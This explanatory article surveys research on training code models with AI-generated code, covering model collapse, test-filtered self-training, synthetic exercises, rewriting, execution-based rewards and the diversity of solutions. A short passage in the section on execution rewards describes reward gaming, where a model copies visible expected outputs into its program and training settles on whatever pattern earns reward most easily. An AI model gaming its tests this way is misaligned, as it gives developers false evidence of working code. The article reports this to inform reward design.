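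*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with ordinary text that used OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, each model wrote a billion tokens and continued its pre-training on them. The average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0 for the smaller model and from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6 for the larger, depending on how the researchers prompted the models. Perplexity on the original training text rose by 5 to 9 percent.

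After the same models trained on a billion tokens of real text from a curated mix, the smaller one improved to 60.6 and the larger one stayed at 65.3. This means the generated text, rather than the training procedure, caused the damage. But the damage was one or two points, whereas Song and colleagues saw models lose more than half their score. A billion tokens is a far broader sample than 5,000 programs, and the training recipe was the one OLMo-2's developers had used for its second stage of pre-training. This makes it more likely that narrow data and heavy fine-tuning caused a large part of the collapse in the code experiment.

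Nakamura and colleagues also tested whether the 7-billion-parameter model could filter its own output. They had it write three times as much text as they needed, then trained on the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. The average scores were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5, compared with 59.5 for unfiltered text and 59.9 for the untouched model. At best, filtering by perplexity brought the average back to its starting point. The researchers suspected that the generated text lacked variety, but their measure of variety didn't track the scores. When GPT-4o compared samples of the generated text and the original corpus, it preferred the original in most cases, and by a wider margin in each round.

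### Ten generations of drift

*Chasing Shadows*, a paper about research mistakes by Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), reviews 72 papers on language models and security. Ten of those papers used model-written training data, and none of the ten discussed model collapse. To show why this matters, the researchers repeated on code the recursive training experiment that Shumailov and colleagues had run on Wikipedia text.

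In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on 50,000 Python samples. The model then continued the first 128 tokens of each sample with up to 2,048 more, and the results became the training set for the next model. They did this for ten generations, replacing all the data each time. The starting data was also AI-written. StarCoder2 had generated it for its own training, and StarCoder2's developers had kept only samples that ran.

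Evertz and colleagues measured the change by computing the first fine-tuned model's perplexity on the output of each later generation. The average and variance both rose steadily, so some programs remained predictable to that model while others became very hard to predict. They interpret this as degradation and warn that retrained models might introduce subtle bugs.

The experiment shows that the models' output drifted, but not whether the code got worse, because nobody ran the programs. Perplexity under the first model rises whenever later models write differently, for better or worse, and it can also miss real damage. If the tenth-generation model had answered every prompt with the same three familiar lines, which is the classic picture of collapse, its perplexity would probably have fallen. The rise does suggest that the models were not simply settling on their most typical output. Shumailov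 and colleagues instead measured how well later models predicted the original articles, which shows what a model has forgotten. The researchers who ran the code experiment describe their case studies as illustrations, not as estimates of how large the effects are in general.

### A loop that improved the model

Poesia, Henniger and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Disco*, built a loop with a much stricter external check. They worked with verified programs, which carry a specification (a precise statement of what the code must do) and a proof that the code meets it. For a sorting function, the specification might require that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. A program called a verifier checks the proof. Human-written examples are scarce, and the largest public collection for Dafny, one of the three languages they used, had fewer than 800 files.

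Anthropic's Claude models wrote the first batch of programs. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on that batch, let it write more, and fine-tuned it again on everything collected so far, for five rounds. This is accumulation, and the model was about five times the size of the largest one Song and colleagues used. It started new programs, repaired programs that the verifier had rejected, and extended programs that already worked.

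A gate that only checks proofs could reward a model for writing trivial programs, since those are easy to verify. To prevent this, Poesia and colleagues also selected for rarity. They described each program by four features, including its pattern of loops and the length of its functions, and gave it a score on each:

surprisal = −log(share of programs with the same value)

Rarer patterns score higher. A loop pattern found in half of all programs scores 0.7, and one found in 1 in 1,000 scores 6.9. The researchers ranked the programs on each feature, took each program's best rank, and trained only on the top third of the verified programs. If a pattern appears in 1 percent of the verified programs and all of those make the cut, it will appear in 3 percent of the training data. In the recursion, this rule gives rare patterns an amplification factor of up to 3, whereas the perplexity gate favors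 patterns that are already typical.

After five rounds, the Qwen model matched or beat Claude at all three jobs. Claude had succeeded at starting new programs 11 percent of the time in Verus, a verification tool for the Rust language, and 23 percent of the time in Dafny. The programs also became more varied on the four selected features, and ended more varied than Claude's first batch on all but the length of proofs in Verus. The median size of a Dafny program's largest function or proof grew from 13 lines to 21.

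Variety did not improve in every respect. The logical annotations, which help the verifier find a proof, were still less varied in form in the final Qwen programs in Dafny than in Claude's, and those in human-written programs were more varied than either. The selection rule did not reward that feature. So selection can reliably steer a loop towards variety only in the features that people measure.

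The gains extended to human-written code. In one test, models had to add missing annotations to existing programs. After fine-tuning on the project's data, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B succeeded on 43.0 percent of Verus programs at the first attempt, up from 8.7 percent, matching Claude Opus 4.5. On Dafny programs, its success rate with 16 attempts rose from 19.5 to 40.4 percent.

The loop also relied on outside input, however. Claude supplied the first examples, and the verifier's standard stayed the same as the model changed. Human material entered in every round, because each new program began from a randomly chosen README (a GitHub project's introductory file) and snippets of the language's documentation. When the ideas came from the models alone, the programs' themes narrowed to a few. Nakamura and colleagues, who studied text, had similarly attributed other researchers' successes with self-training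 to the human design of their pipelines. *Formal Disco* combines a stronger gate, accumulation, outside ideas, a larger model and selection for rarity, so its success can't be credited to any one of them.

### What carries over to real training

Labs train on mixtures of real and generated data, but no one has yet reported a recursive experiment on code with a mixture like theirs. In the closest experiment, described in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained a GPT-style model from scratch over many generations, varying the proportions of real and generated data. The model generated logical expressions, which resemble code in that a program can check them for correctness, much as tests check code. According to Song and colleagues' summary, the share of generated data was the main predictor of collapse.

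The code experiments differ most from practice in their share of fresh data. With no fresh data, every bias compounds. A pattern that each model amplifies by a factor of 1.2 becomes 2.5 times as common in five rounds, and one with a factor of 0.8 falls to a third of its original frequency. With as much fresh data as The Stack v3 probably contains, the frequency of both patterns would barely change. Full replacement is a useful stress test because it exposes a model's biases quickly, but the speed of change in these experiments is almost no guide to how fast public code changes.

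Small models also exaggerate the problem. The four models that Song and colleagues tested date from 2022 to 2024 and initially failed most HumanEval+ problems, so most of the programs they learned from were probably wrong. Current models write correct code far more often, and agents usually run tests before they commit anything. A model whose output is 95 percent correct passes on far fewer errors, although it can still pass on a narrow style. The experiments also fine-tune a finished model on one narrow batch, whereas a lab that pre-trains a new model mixes AI-written code with trillions of other tokens, which makes the sudden forgetting seen in round one less likely.

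In other respects the experiments may be too mild. The runs on code lasted 20 rounds at most, and most were far shorter, so they couldn't show the slow loss of rare techniques. Each followed a single line of models, so they also couldn't show competing models becoming more alike. Pass@1 on short Python exercises would miss both effects, along with insecure code that passes its tests. The benchmarks contain almost nothing like an unusual language or an obscure compiler bug, where in theory the first losses should appear.

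A better test would pre-train a series of modestly sized models from scratch on code, raising the AI-written share in steps from 10 to 50 percent. Each model's published-style output would join the next corpus, which would also keep the human code from earlier generations. A matched series would train on the same amount of human code alone. Besides test scores, researchers would need to count distinct correct solutions, scan for security flaws and check performance in rare languages. If the series with half its code from models did as well as the human-only series on all these measures for several generations, there would be much less reason to fear collapse from incidental AI code.

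## Why generated code can also improve a model

Only one loop in the last section improved its model, and it put every program through a proof checker. Ordinary code rarely comes with a proof, but a computer can still compile it, run it and compare the result with the correct one, which it can't do with an essay. Each test run adds information that did not come from the model, even when no person writes any of the code.

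In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) showed the effect with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and 374 beginner-level Python problems from MBPP. They fine-tuned the model on its own solutions for five rounds, with and without tests to remove the wrong ones. For comparison, they fine-tuned it once on human-written solutions.

| Training data | New problems solved | Training problems solved in one attempt | Training problems solved within 32 attempts |
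|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.4% | 22.7% | 69.8% |
| Human solutions, one round | 25.8% | 92.5% | 99.7% |
| All of its own programs | 19.4% | 22.7% | 39.6% |
| Only its own correct programs | 32.0% | 62.6% | 69.0% |
| Its own correct programs, plus extra attempts at problems it had failed | 32.8% | 69.0% | 84.0% |

The model improved when tests filtered its training data and got worse when they didn't. Filtering made it far more reliable on the training problems, but it could solve no more of them within 32 attempts than before, because a filter can't add programs that the model never writes. In the last row, the training data also included answers from the original model, which used all its attempts on problems that the current model had failed. With these answers, the current model could solve more of the training problems but barely improved on new ones, perhaps because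 374 problems are too few to learn much from.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, explain the difference with a theorem called the data processing inequality, by which no amount of processing can add information about the thing that the data describe. Let X be the task, Z the current model, Z′ the next one, and S a signal from outside, such as test results. Then:

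I(X; Z′) ≤ I(X; Z) + I(X; S | Z)

The term I(X; Z) is the information the model has about the task, and the last term is what the signal adds to it. Without tests the last term is zero, so a model that trains on its own output can at best stay as good as it was. The signal also has to stay independent of the model. Li and colleagues trained a judge on its own earlier verdicts, and it became stricter each round until it rejected nearly everything, although the answers never changed.

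The inequality limits what a model can know, which is not the same as how well it performs. A model may sometimes produce the right answer without being able to pick it out. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a small model to calculate eigenvalues, a standard problem in linear algebra, and had it propose 50 answers to each problem. At least one answer was within 1 percent of the correct value for 60.4 percent of the problems, but the answer the model ranked highest was that close for only 19.2 percent. Tests are valuable largely because they pick out good work that the model can already do.

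Tests also have limits as an independent check. Running a program shows what it returns, but the expected result comes from whoever wrote the test. If the same model writes the program and the test, both can contain the same misunderstanding.

### Generated lessons and exercises

Labs can have one model write teaching material for another. The approach became well known with phi-1, a Microsoft code model with 1.3 billion parameters. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued that public code is poor teaching material because much of it is setup code or depends on other files. They trained phi-1 on about 6 billion tokens of the more instructive public code and web pages, plus just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks written by GPT-3.5. They then fine-tuned it on 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions, also written by GPT-3.5.

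A model simply asked for exercises writes the same few repeatedly, so the researchers varied the topics and audiences of the textbooks and the function names in the exercises. Later pipelines do something similar. For example, in the 2025 study *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, each generated chapter starts from keywords drawn at random from a web crawl.

In the controls for phi-1, a smaller model with 350 million parameters solved 12.2 percent of HumanEval after training on unfiltered code, 17.7 percent with filtered code, and 20.1 percent with filtered code and textbooks. So choosing better human code helped more than adding the textbooks. The exercises helped far more than either, raising the 1.3-billion-parameter model from 29 to 50.6 percent, above GPT-3.5's 47 percent. But every exercise asked for a Python function that fits a short description, as HumanEval does, so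 part of the gain probably came from practice at that kind of question.

Datasets made with this method have since grown by a factor of hundreds. In *UltraData-Code*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built about 150 billion tokens of exercises in 11 programming languages. For each exercise, a model turned a real GitHub file into a task, an analysis, a solution and candidate tests. Starting from real files keeps the variety of human code in the data, but a bug in the original file could carry over into both the solution and the tests.

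Each run started from the same one-billion-parameter model and trained it on 10 billion tokens of code. Selecting files that contain real algorithms, instead of ordinary cleaned code, raised pass@1 by 7.8 percentage points on EvalPlus, a set of Python problems with extra tests. Replacing half of those tokens with generated exercises added another 8.4 points, and 8.1 points on MultiPL-E, which covers other languages. Both gains were larger with 100 billion tokens. The exercises therefore improved the model more than the human code they replaced, even though that code had already been carefully selected.

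These benchmarks again consist of short, self-contained problems. Tu and colleagues found that files devoted to algorithms make up only 3.7 percent of Python files and about 1.7 percent of the tokens, so training data that is half exercises contains far more benchmark-like material than GitHub does. The benchmarks don't show whether this mix also helps a model maintain a large project. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) describes one attempt to teach that skill, in which a model reconstructs the steps an agent might have taken to build a whole repository.

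Synthetic data can also be a poor substitute for real data when it has to imitate people. *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development* (2026) reports that model-written simulations of developers' activity worked badly as training data on their own. Training on them before real data did help, raising one model's pass@1 from 5.8 to 7.6 percent.

### Rewriting code before training on it

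A lab can have a model clean up existing code instead of inventing new material. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called SwallowCode from the Python files in The Stack v2. They dropped files that did not compile, then files that scored below 7 out of 10 on an automatic style checker, which cut the set from 41 million files to 24 million.

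Llama-3.3-70B, a large model from Meta, then rewrote every remaining file twice. The first pass applied Google's style guide for Python, with clear names, type hints and short descriptions of functions. The second made each file run on its own, replaced slow algorithms and turned trivial snippets into useful examples. A single pass with both sets of instructions often gave worse code.

To measure each stage, the researchers continued the pre-training of Llama-3.1-8B for 50 billion tokens, 16 percent of them code, and varied only the code between runs. The two filters together added one or two points on HumanEval. The first rewriting pass, for style, added seven to nine points, and the second added five or six. The finished dataset beat Stack-Edu, a selection of human-written code that a model had helped to grade, by 17.0 points. When they started from Qwen2-7B instead, the lead was 10.3 points.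 Having the large model score files and drop the weak ones gained less than a point, and rewriting took only 22 percent more computation than scoring.

None of the four stages runs the code. The new information comes from the human-written originals and from the rewriting model, which is much larger than the model being trained. This can bring a weak model closer to a strong one, but it is no reason to expect the strongest model to improve by rewriting its own training data.

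A model trained on rewritten code also picks up the habits of the model that rewrote it. After the style pass, scores on MBPP fell by about 10 points, because many of its tests call functions by unconventional names and the trained model tended to use conventional ones. Fujii and colleagues reasonably dropped MBPP as a measure of skill, but the fall shows how strongly a model can adopt a naming convention. They also warn that their dataset may reflect the solutions Llama tends to produce. *On the Effectiveness of Training Data Optimization for LLM-based Code Generation* (2025) found the same pattern across several techniques. Those that changed the training code most brought the largest gains and also most influenced the style and structure of the model's code.

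Companies adopted the method quickly. Nvidia had Qwen3 32B rewrite all the raw Python in its corpus and found that this improved code generation, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of 10.6 trillion tokens that mixes raw code with model-written reviews, rewrites and translations. Mellum2's developers found synthetic code a useful complement to raw code, particularly for smaller models.

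In *CodeAlchemy*, Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026) ran more than 1.3 million files in 14 languages and recorded what happened step by step, such as which branch a program took and what its variables held. A model that trains on these records learns facts about programs that came from running them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted only 5.6 percent of the records exactly, so models had a lot to learn from them.

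### Rewards from running the code

Reinforcement learning uses test results more directly. Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models on about 12,700 problems from programming competitions. The model writes a program, and the system runs it on a few public tests. If any fail, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to three attempts in total. The reward is then 1 if the program passes a larger set of private tests and −1 if it fails any of them. A response with no valid code carries a penalty of 0.2, and another penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

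Training makes attempts that score better than expected more likely and attempts that score worse less likely. If the reward is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, a model that solves a problem 30 percent of the time has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. A success is then 1.4 above expectation, and a failure is 0.6 below. Training on filtered programs uses only the successes, whereas here the model also learns what to avoid from its failures.

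The larger model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 40.1 percent of the test problems after training, up from 27.5 percent, and the smaller one, with 8 billion, solved 16.0 percent, up from 10.5. Before training, error messages barely helped the models. After training, the models used the messages to repair their programs, and the repairs mostly stopped working when the researchers swapped in error messages from unrelated problems. The larger model also improved from 75.0 to 80.4 percent on HumanEval+, although it had trained only on competition problems.

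The gains were smaller when the models had 100 attempts, with the larger model improving from 50.3 to 54.5 percent. Gehring and colleagues took this as a sign that reinforcement learning had made the model's answers less varied, a question the next section discusses.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, made training with rewards from automatic checks widely known. Li and colleagues note that its training rewarded a fixed output format as well as correct answers, and that the model then used the format on every kind of task. By 2026, training with rewards from automatic checks was standard. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the simplest effective way to train agents, and describes a reward equal to the share of tests passed, which gives a nearly correct program some credit.

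The guide also says that a model can't cheat a well-written test suite, but that depends heavily on how well the tests are written. Gehring and colleagues kept their reward tests hidden because a model that sees the expected outputs can copy them into its program. Li and colleagues argue more generally that training settles on whichever pattern earns the reward most easily. In one of their projects, all the correct answers came from a model that wrote at length and all the incorrect ones from a terse model, so their judge learned to prefer long answers.

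### How much a test can filter out

Suppose 30 percent of a model's programs are correct, and the tests pass 95 percent of the correct programs and 10 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 programs, 285 of the 300 correct ones pass and so do 70 of the 700 wrong ones. The accepted set has 355 programs, of which 80 percent are correct. In general:

correct share after testing = c·φ / (c·φ + (1 − c)·ψ)

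Here c is the correct share before testing, φ the pass rate of correct programs and ψ that of wrong ones. The result depends on the model as well as the tests:

| Correct before testing | Correct after, if 10% of wrong programs pass | Correct after, if 40% of wrong programs pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% | 11% |
| 30% | 80% | 50% |
| 60% | 93% | 78% |

Filtering generated code with the same tests leaves nearly clean data if a strong model wrote the code and mostly wrong data if a weak model did. This is one reason results from small models do not carry over well to large ones.

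Feng and colleagues worked out how bad the generator can be before testing stops helping. In their simplified setting, each question has one right and one wrong answer, and the amount of data is unlimited. Training on the accepted answers then leads to a perfect model as long as the share of wrong answers before testing stays below:

1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

At this limit, accepted right and wrong answers are equally common. With φ = 0.95 and ψ = 0.10 the limit is about 90 percent, so the example, at 70 percent, is well below it. With the weaker tests in the last column, the limit drops to about 70 percent, which leaves the example almost no margin. Real programs can be wrong in many ways. If the accepted mistakes are all different, correct code may still be the most common answer beyond the limit, but a single shared bug behaves much like the wrong answer in the theorem.

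A stronger model is not always better at selecting training data. Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 write news summaries, and the model trained on the summaries Llama-2 selected was better than the one trained on those selected by the stronger Llama-3.

A stricter check on generated answers is not always better. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, studied a model that fits a straight-line relationship and trains on those of its own answers that pass a check. Tightening the check makes the accepted answers more accurate, but leaves fewer of them and changes which questions they cover. When training updated only some of the model's parameters, as low-compute fine-tuning methods do, the error first fell and then rose as the check tightened. For code, a very demanding test suite might accept mostly easy programs, and the model would then train mostly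 on what it can already do.

### Where a tested loop ends up

Repeating the cycle is less promising than it first looks. If the next model reproduced the accepted set exactly, 80 percent of its programs would be correct. Another pass through the same tests would raise that to 97 percent if it were a matter of luck whether a wrong program passed. It rarely is, because some bugs never show up in a given set of tests.

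If all 70 of the wrong programs that passed share one such bug, its share rises from 7 percent of the model's output to 20 percent of the accepted set, an amplification factor of 2.8. In the next round, the tests catch none of the programs with the bug but still reject 5 percent of the correct ones, so the bug's share of the accepted set rises to 20.5 percent, and then to 21.4 percent the round after. With no fresh data, more than half of the accepted programs would have the bug after 29 rounds.

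*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proved a general version of this for linear regression. Filtering reduces random error, so a model improves at first. Over many rounds, though, it moves towards the verifier's "knowledge center", the answer that the verifier treats as right. If the verifier has no bias, that answer is the true one. With a slight bias, the model improves and then levels off or gets worse, and with a strong bias it ends up worse than it started. The verifier's strictness affects only how quickly the model moves towards the knowledge center.

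Their experiments with images gave similar results. They trained a generator of handwritten digits on only 500 real images, then for 40 rounds on its own output. A checker trained on 60,000 real images kept the most convincing tenth of that output, and without it the images deteriorated badly. The best model trained with the checker scored 21.2 on a standard measure of distance from real images (lower is better), close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000. It improved no further partly because the checker rejected too many of the digits that were hard to draw.

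*Grounded Scaling* (2026) concludes that a verifier moves collapse elsewhere rather than eliminating it. This is an improvement because developers can measure and repair the errors of a fixed test suite. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) warns of a worse case, in which each party checks data against its own limited sample of the world and this checking causes collapse.

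How much variety survives depends on how finely the filter distinguishes between outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies loops in which people pick their favorite from several outputs and the next model trains on the picks. In the limit, only the highest-rated outputs survive, in the same proportions to one another as at the start. A pass-or-fail test rates every passing program equally, so in theory it leaves the mix of correct solutions unchanged. If a reviewer even slightly prefers one correct style, all the others eventually vanish. The proof assumes perfect learning from unlimited data, and real training loses variety in other ways too.

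Ferbach and colleagues proved that a model stays within a bounded distance of the best one if every training round includes a fixed share of real data. People's tastes can also shift towards what models show them. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* that when this happens, whichever option starts with an advantage takes over unless the share of outside data is large enough.

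### What tests miss

Most tests check what a program returns for ordinary inputs. An insecure function that pastes a user's name straight into a database query returns the right record for every normal name, so it passes unless a test attacks it. Secure and insecure versions therefore pass equally often. Testing removes the broken versions of both but leaves the proportion of insecure code among the working programs unchanged.

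Tests also don't measure whether people can read the code or how much an edit changes existing code. *CROCODIL* (2026) reports that models change more than they need to when they edit code that another model wrote. In 14 of 16 pairings, they edited the other model's code more heavily than their own. The researchers then trained Olmo3 7B, a small open model, with one reward for passing tests and another for keeping edits small. Its edits shrank by about half, and its programs built and passed tests more often, except when it was editing its own code. Prompt instructions had not achieved this consistently.

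Labs can add similar checks for any quality they can score. Security scanners can detect known weaknesses, and similarity measures can favor unusual solutions, as in the loop with formal proofs. Good design is harder to score, and using another model as the judge brings back the problem of shared preferences.

All of this also depends on control over the data. *SynthSentry* points out that the known remedies for collapse assume that the lab runs the loop, knows which model produced the data or has labels for it. None of these assumptions holds for AI-written code that enters the training data incidentally.

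### Rising benchmark scores

Scores on coding and general benchmarks kept rising through 2026, while AI's share of new code rose steeply. The newest models solve harder problems than their predecessors and work on them for longer without help. If training on AI-written code generally made models worse, the newest models should have begun to stall or slip. This is good evidence against collapse, meaning a sudden or steady fall in quality, at least at the present share of AI-written code.

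The evidence is weaker for future models, because training data lags behind current code. Tu and colleagues published their dataset in October 2026, but they stopped downloading repositories in October 2025, before most of the surge in code written by agents. Most models that will learn from large amounts of 2026 code have probably not been trained yet.

Harm from AI-written code could also be hidden by other improvements, since labs have added computing power, better filters and far more training on test results. Li and colleagues observe that progress has been fastest in fields with reliable automatic checks, such as mathematics and code. Scores could rise even if incidental AI code slightly slowed models' progress, as long as checked synthetic data sped it up by much more. To separate these effects, a lab would have to train a matching model without the incidental code, and no leading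 lab has published such a comparison.

Benchmarks also resemble the gates, because both accept any program that passes the tests. A model that drifts towards what its tests reward should therefore score better, including in the early rounds with a slightly biased verifier. Because pass@1 doesn't measure variety, rising scores are weak evidence of whether models' solutions and design habits are narrowing.

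## Whether models' solutions become less varied

Two programs that pass the same tests can differ in wording, structure or algorithm. Code can become more alike in one of these ways while staying varied in another, so each needs its own measure.

### Measuring variety

A program's wording is its literal text, including names and formatting. Researchers usually compare the wording of two programs by counting the tokens they share, as corpus builders do to find near-copies, so renamed variables count as a difference.

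A program's structure is the arrangement of its loops, branches and function calls. A parser can turn a program into a syntax tree, in which each loop or branch contains the statements inside it. The distance between two programs is the number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other. JPlag, a tool for catching plagiarism, uses a quicker method. It translates each program into a sequence of structural tokens, mostly ignoring names, and looks for matching stretches. *Beyond Pass@k* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2026) compares two functions that find the largest value in a mixed list by the same steps but with different variable names. Their overlap in single tokens is 0.45, but JPlag gives them a similarity of 1.

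Programs can solve the same problem with different algorithms, or methods. For example, to count the three-digit passwords that use only the digits 1 to N, a program could compute N × N × N, or it could list every password and count them. In *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?*, Lee, Chon and colleagues (2025) had a language model explain pairs of programs and judge whether they used the same approach, then grouped the programs by its judgments. Language models make mistakes in such judgments. This one judged that the two password programs used the same method, but a human reviewer disagreed.

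Simply counting the groups gives too much credit to a method that appears only once. Lee and colleagues therefore also calculate an effective number of algorithms, where p is the share of answers in each group:

effective number = exp(−the sum, over all groups, of p × ln p)

Suppose ten correct answers split 7, 2 and 1 among three algorithms. Multiplying each share by its natural log and adding the results gives 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about −0.80. Reversing the sign and taking the exponential gives exp(0.80), or about 2.2. An even three-way split would give 3, and ten answers with the same algorithm would give 1.

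### Models compared with human programmers

Lee and colleagues applied this measure to correct solutions of problems from two programming-contest sites. The table shows their results for the easiest problems.

| Who wrote the solutions | AtCoder: solved within 10 attempts | AtCoder: effective algorithms | Codeforces: solved within 10 attempts | Codeforces: effective algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
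| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, before instruction tuning | 67% | 1.65 | 11% | 1.38 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, after instruction tuning | 76% | 1.54 | 20% | 1.46 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B, after instruction tuning | 88% | 1.55 | 31% | 1.72 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 1.22 | 63% | 1.38 |
| People | – | 2.08 | – | 2.31 |

People used more algorithms than any model, on both easy and hard problems. GPT-4o solved the most problems but showed the least variety. Its variety score is slightly lower because it had only 20 attempts per problem, while the DeepSeek models had 100. The gap between people and models is less than one algorithm per problem, because most easy problems have one obvious method that people also prefer.

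*DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) found a wider gap between human and model solutions. The study had 24 models write 50 C++ programs for each of 1,000 contest problems and compared the correct ones with human solutions, typically about 25 per problem. It measured variety with the Vendi score, which applies the same exponential formula to the similarities between all pairs of answers, so the answers don't have to be sorted into groups. Two identical answers score 1, two unrelated answers score 2, and two answers with a similarity of 0.5 score about 1.75. The human solutions scored 14.3, and the most varied model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.8.

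The human score adds up many partial differences, some of them probably matters of personal style, so it does not mean that people found 14 algorithms. The similarity scores come from a small model trained to reproduce larger models' judgements about algorithms, which it does only moderately well. But the same measure applies to both groups, and a threefold gap is too large to dismiss as noise.

Both studies compare one model with many people. This is the right comparison for public code, because a popular model answers the same request from thousands of people who might otherwise have written their own solutions. However, a single programmer who solved the same problem 50 times would probably repeat one method too.

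Jangra and Muresan also tested which differences between human solutions are missing from models' answers. For each problem, they chose two human solutions and checked whether ten answers from a model included both approaches. When the two solutions differed in their overall approach, ordinary answers from Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, included both for 28 percent of the problems, while ten other human solutions did so for 70 percent. The gap was widest when the two differed only in a small implementation choice, the data structure the program uses to store its data. Gemma's answers then included both for 10 percent of the problems, and the human solutions did so for 80 percent.

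### Temperature, size and post-training

Raising the temperature makes solutions a little more varied. In Jangra and Muresan's tests, raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 added about 1 to the score and raising it to 1.2 added another 0.5, but weaker models then wrote fewer correct programs. Showing a model its earlier answers and asking for a different one worked much better. With this method, Gemma 4 31B reached 70.5 percent of the human score for the same number of solutions.

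When the researchers named the approach that models usually didn't use, the share of answers using it rose from 15 to 35 percent, so models can use more methods than they normally do. But developers seldom ask for a different solution once they have one that works, so the AI-written code that gets published mostly uses the model's default approach.

Model size has no consistent effect on how varied the solutions are. DeepSeek Coder's solutions were slightly more varied at 33 billion parameters than at 6.7 billion, but GPT-4o's were less varied than those of either version. The two companies trained their models differently, which may matter more than size.

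Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses, makes its answers more alike. Chon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Is Functional Correctness Enough to Evaluate Code Language Models?*, compared five models before and after tuning. On introductory problems at a temperature of 0.8, the similarity between a model's answers at least doubled for all five, and StarCoder2's rose from 22 to 51 on a scale of 0 to 100. These scores include wrong programs, which untuned models write more often, so part of the increase may come from tuned models making fewer mistakes.

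The results are mixed when only correct programs count. In Lee and colleagues' table, instruction tuning lowered DeepSeek Coder's effective number on AtCoder and raised it on Codeforces. Part of that rise may come from sample size, since the untuned model solved few Codeforces problems and a model with two correct answers can't score above 2.

Gehring and colleagues suspected that reinforcement learning had made their models' answers less varied. Le Bronnec and colleagues tested for this effect on three models and three sets of problems, using JPlag to measure how much a model's answers to the same problem differed. When the reward depended only on correctness, the answers became more alike in 57 percent of the comparisons and more varied in 36 percent. Variety fell by an average of only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and some of that fall may have come from the models writing fewer wrong programs.

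The researchers reversed the effect by adding a bonus for answers that differed structurally from the others in the same batch. Variety rose by 0.30 on average, and pass@1 rose by 16.4 percentage points, compared with 9.5 points under the reward for correctness alone. So training for variety need not reduce accuracy. A model that tries several methods during training may find a correct one for problems where its usual method fails.

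Other results also suggest that narrowing depends on the details of post-training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares several lines of models. Reinforcement learning made answers more varied in one line, mainly on code and summaries, and less varied in another. The first line had already lost most of its variety in earlier stages. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) reports that training on human preferences reduced the variety of wording and syntax in code but not the variety of meaning.

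### Similarity between different companies' models

Using several companies' models can add less variety than asking one model for different answers. When Jangra and Muresan pooled the answers of all 24 models, the variety score rose from 4.8 for the best single model to 6.7, but one model asked for a different answer each time scored 8.8. The models also tended to prefer the methods more popular among people, with a correlation of about 0.7, so a second company's model often repeats the first one's choice.

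Models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Agreement was higher between more accurate models and between models with the same developer or architecture. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, whereas human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

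Long before language models, engineers proposed having separate teams write their own versions of a critical program, so that one version could compensate for another's bugs. This works well only if the versions fail on different inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written versions often failed on the same inputs, because the programmers had read ambiguous instructions in the same way or chosen similar designs.

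Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, using programs from 14 models and old human submissions to a contest site. They paired programs and counted a pair as failing only if both failed on the same input. If a typical program fails on 1 input in 10,000 and failures are independent, a pair fails on 1 in 100 million, a 10,000-fold improvement. The table shows the improvement they measured on two problems.

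| Problem | Average failure rate of one program | Two human programs | Two model programs | One of each | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 (the longest cycle in a number sequence) | 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors (whether n! is divisible by m) | 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

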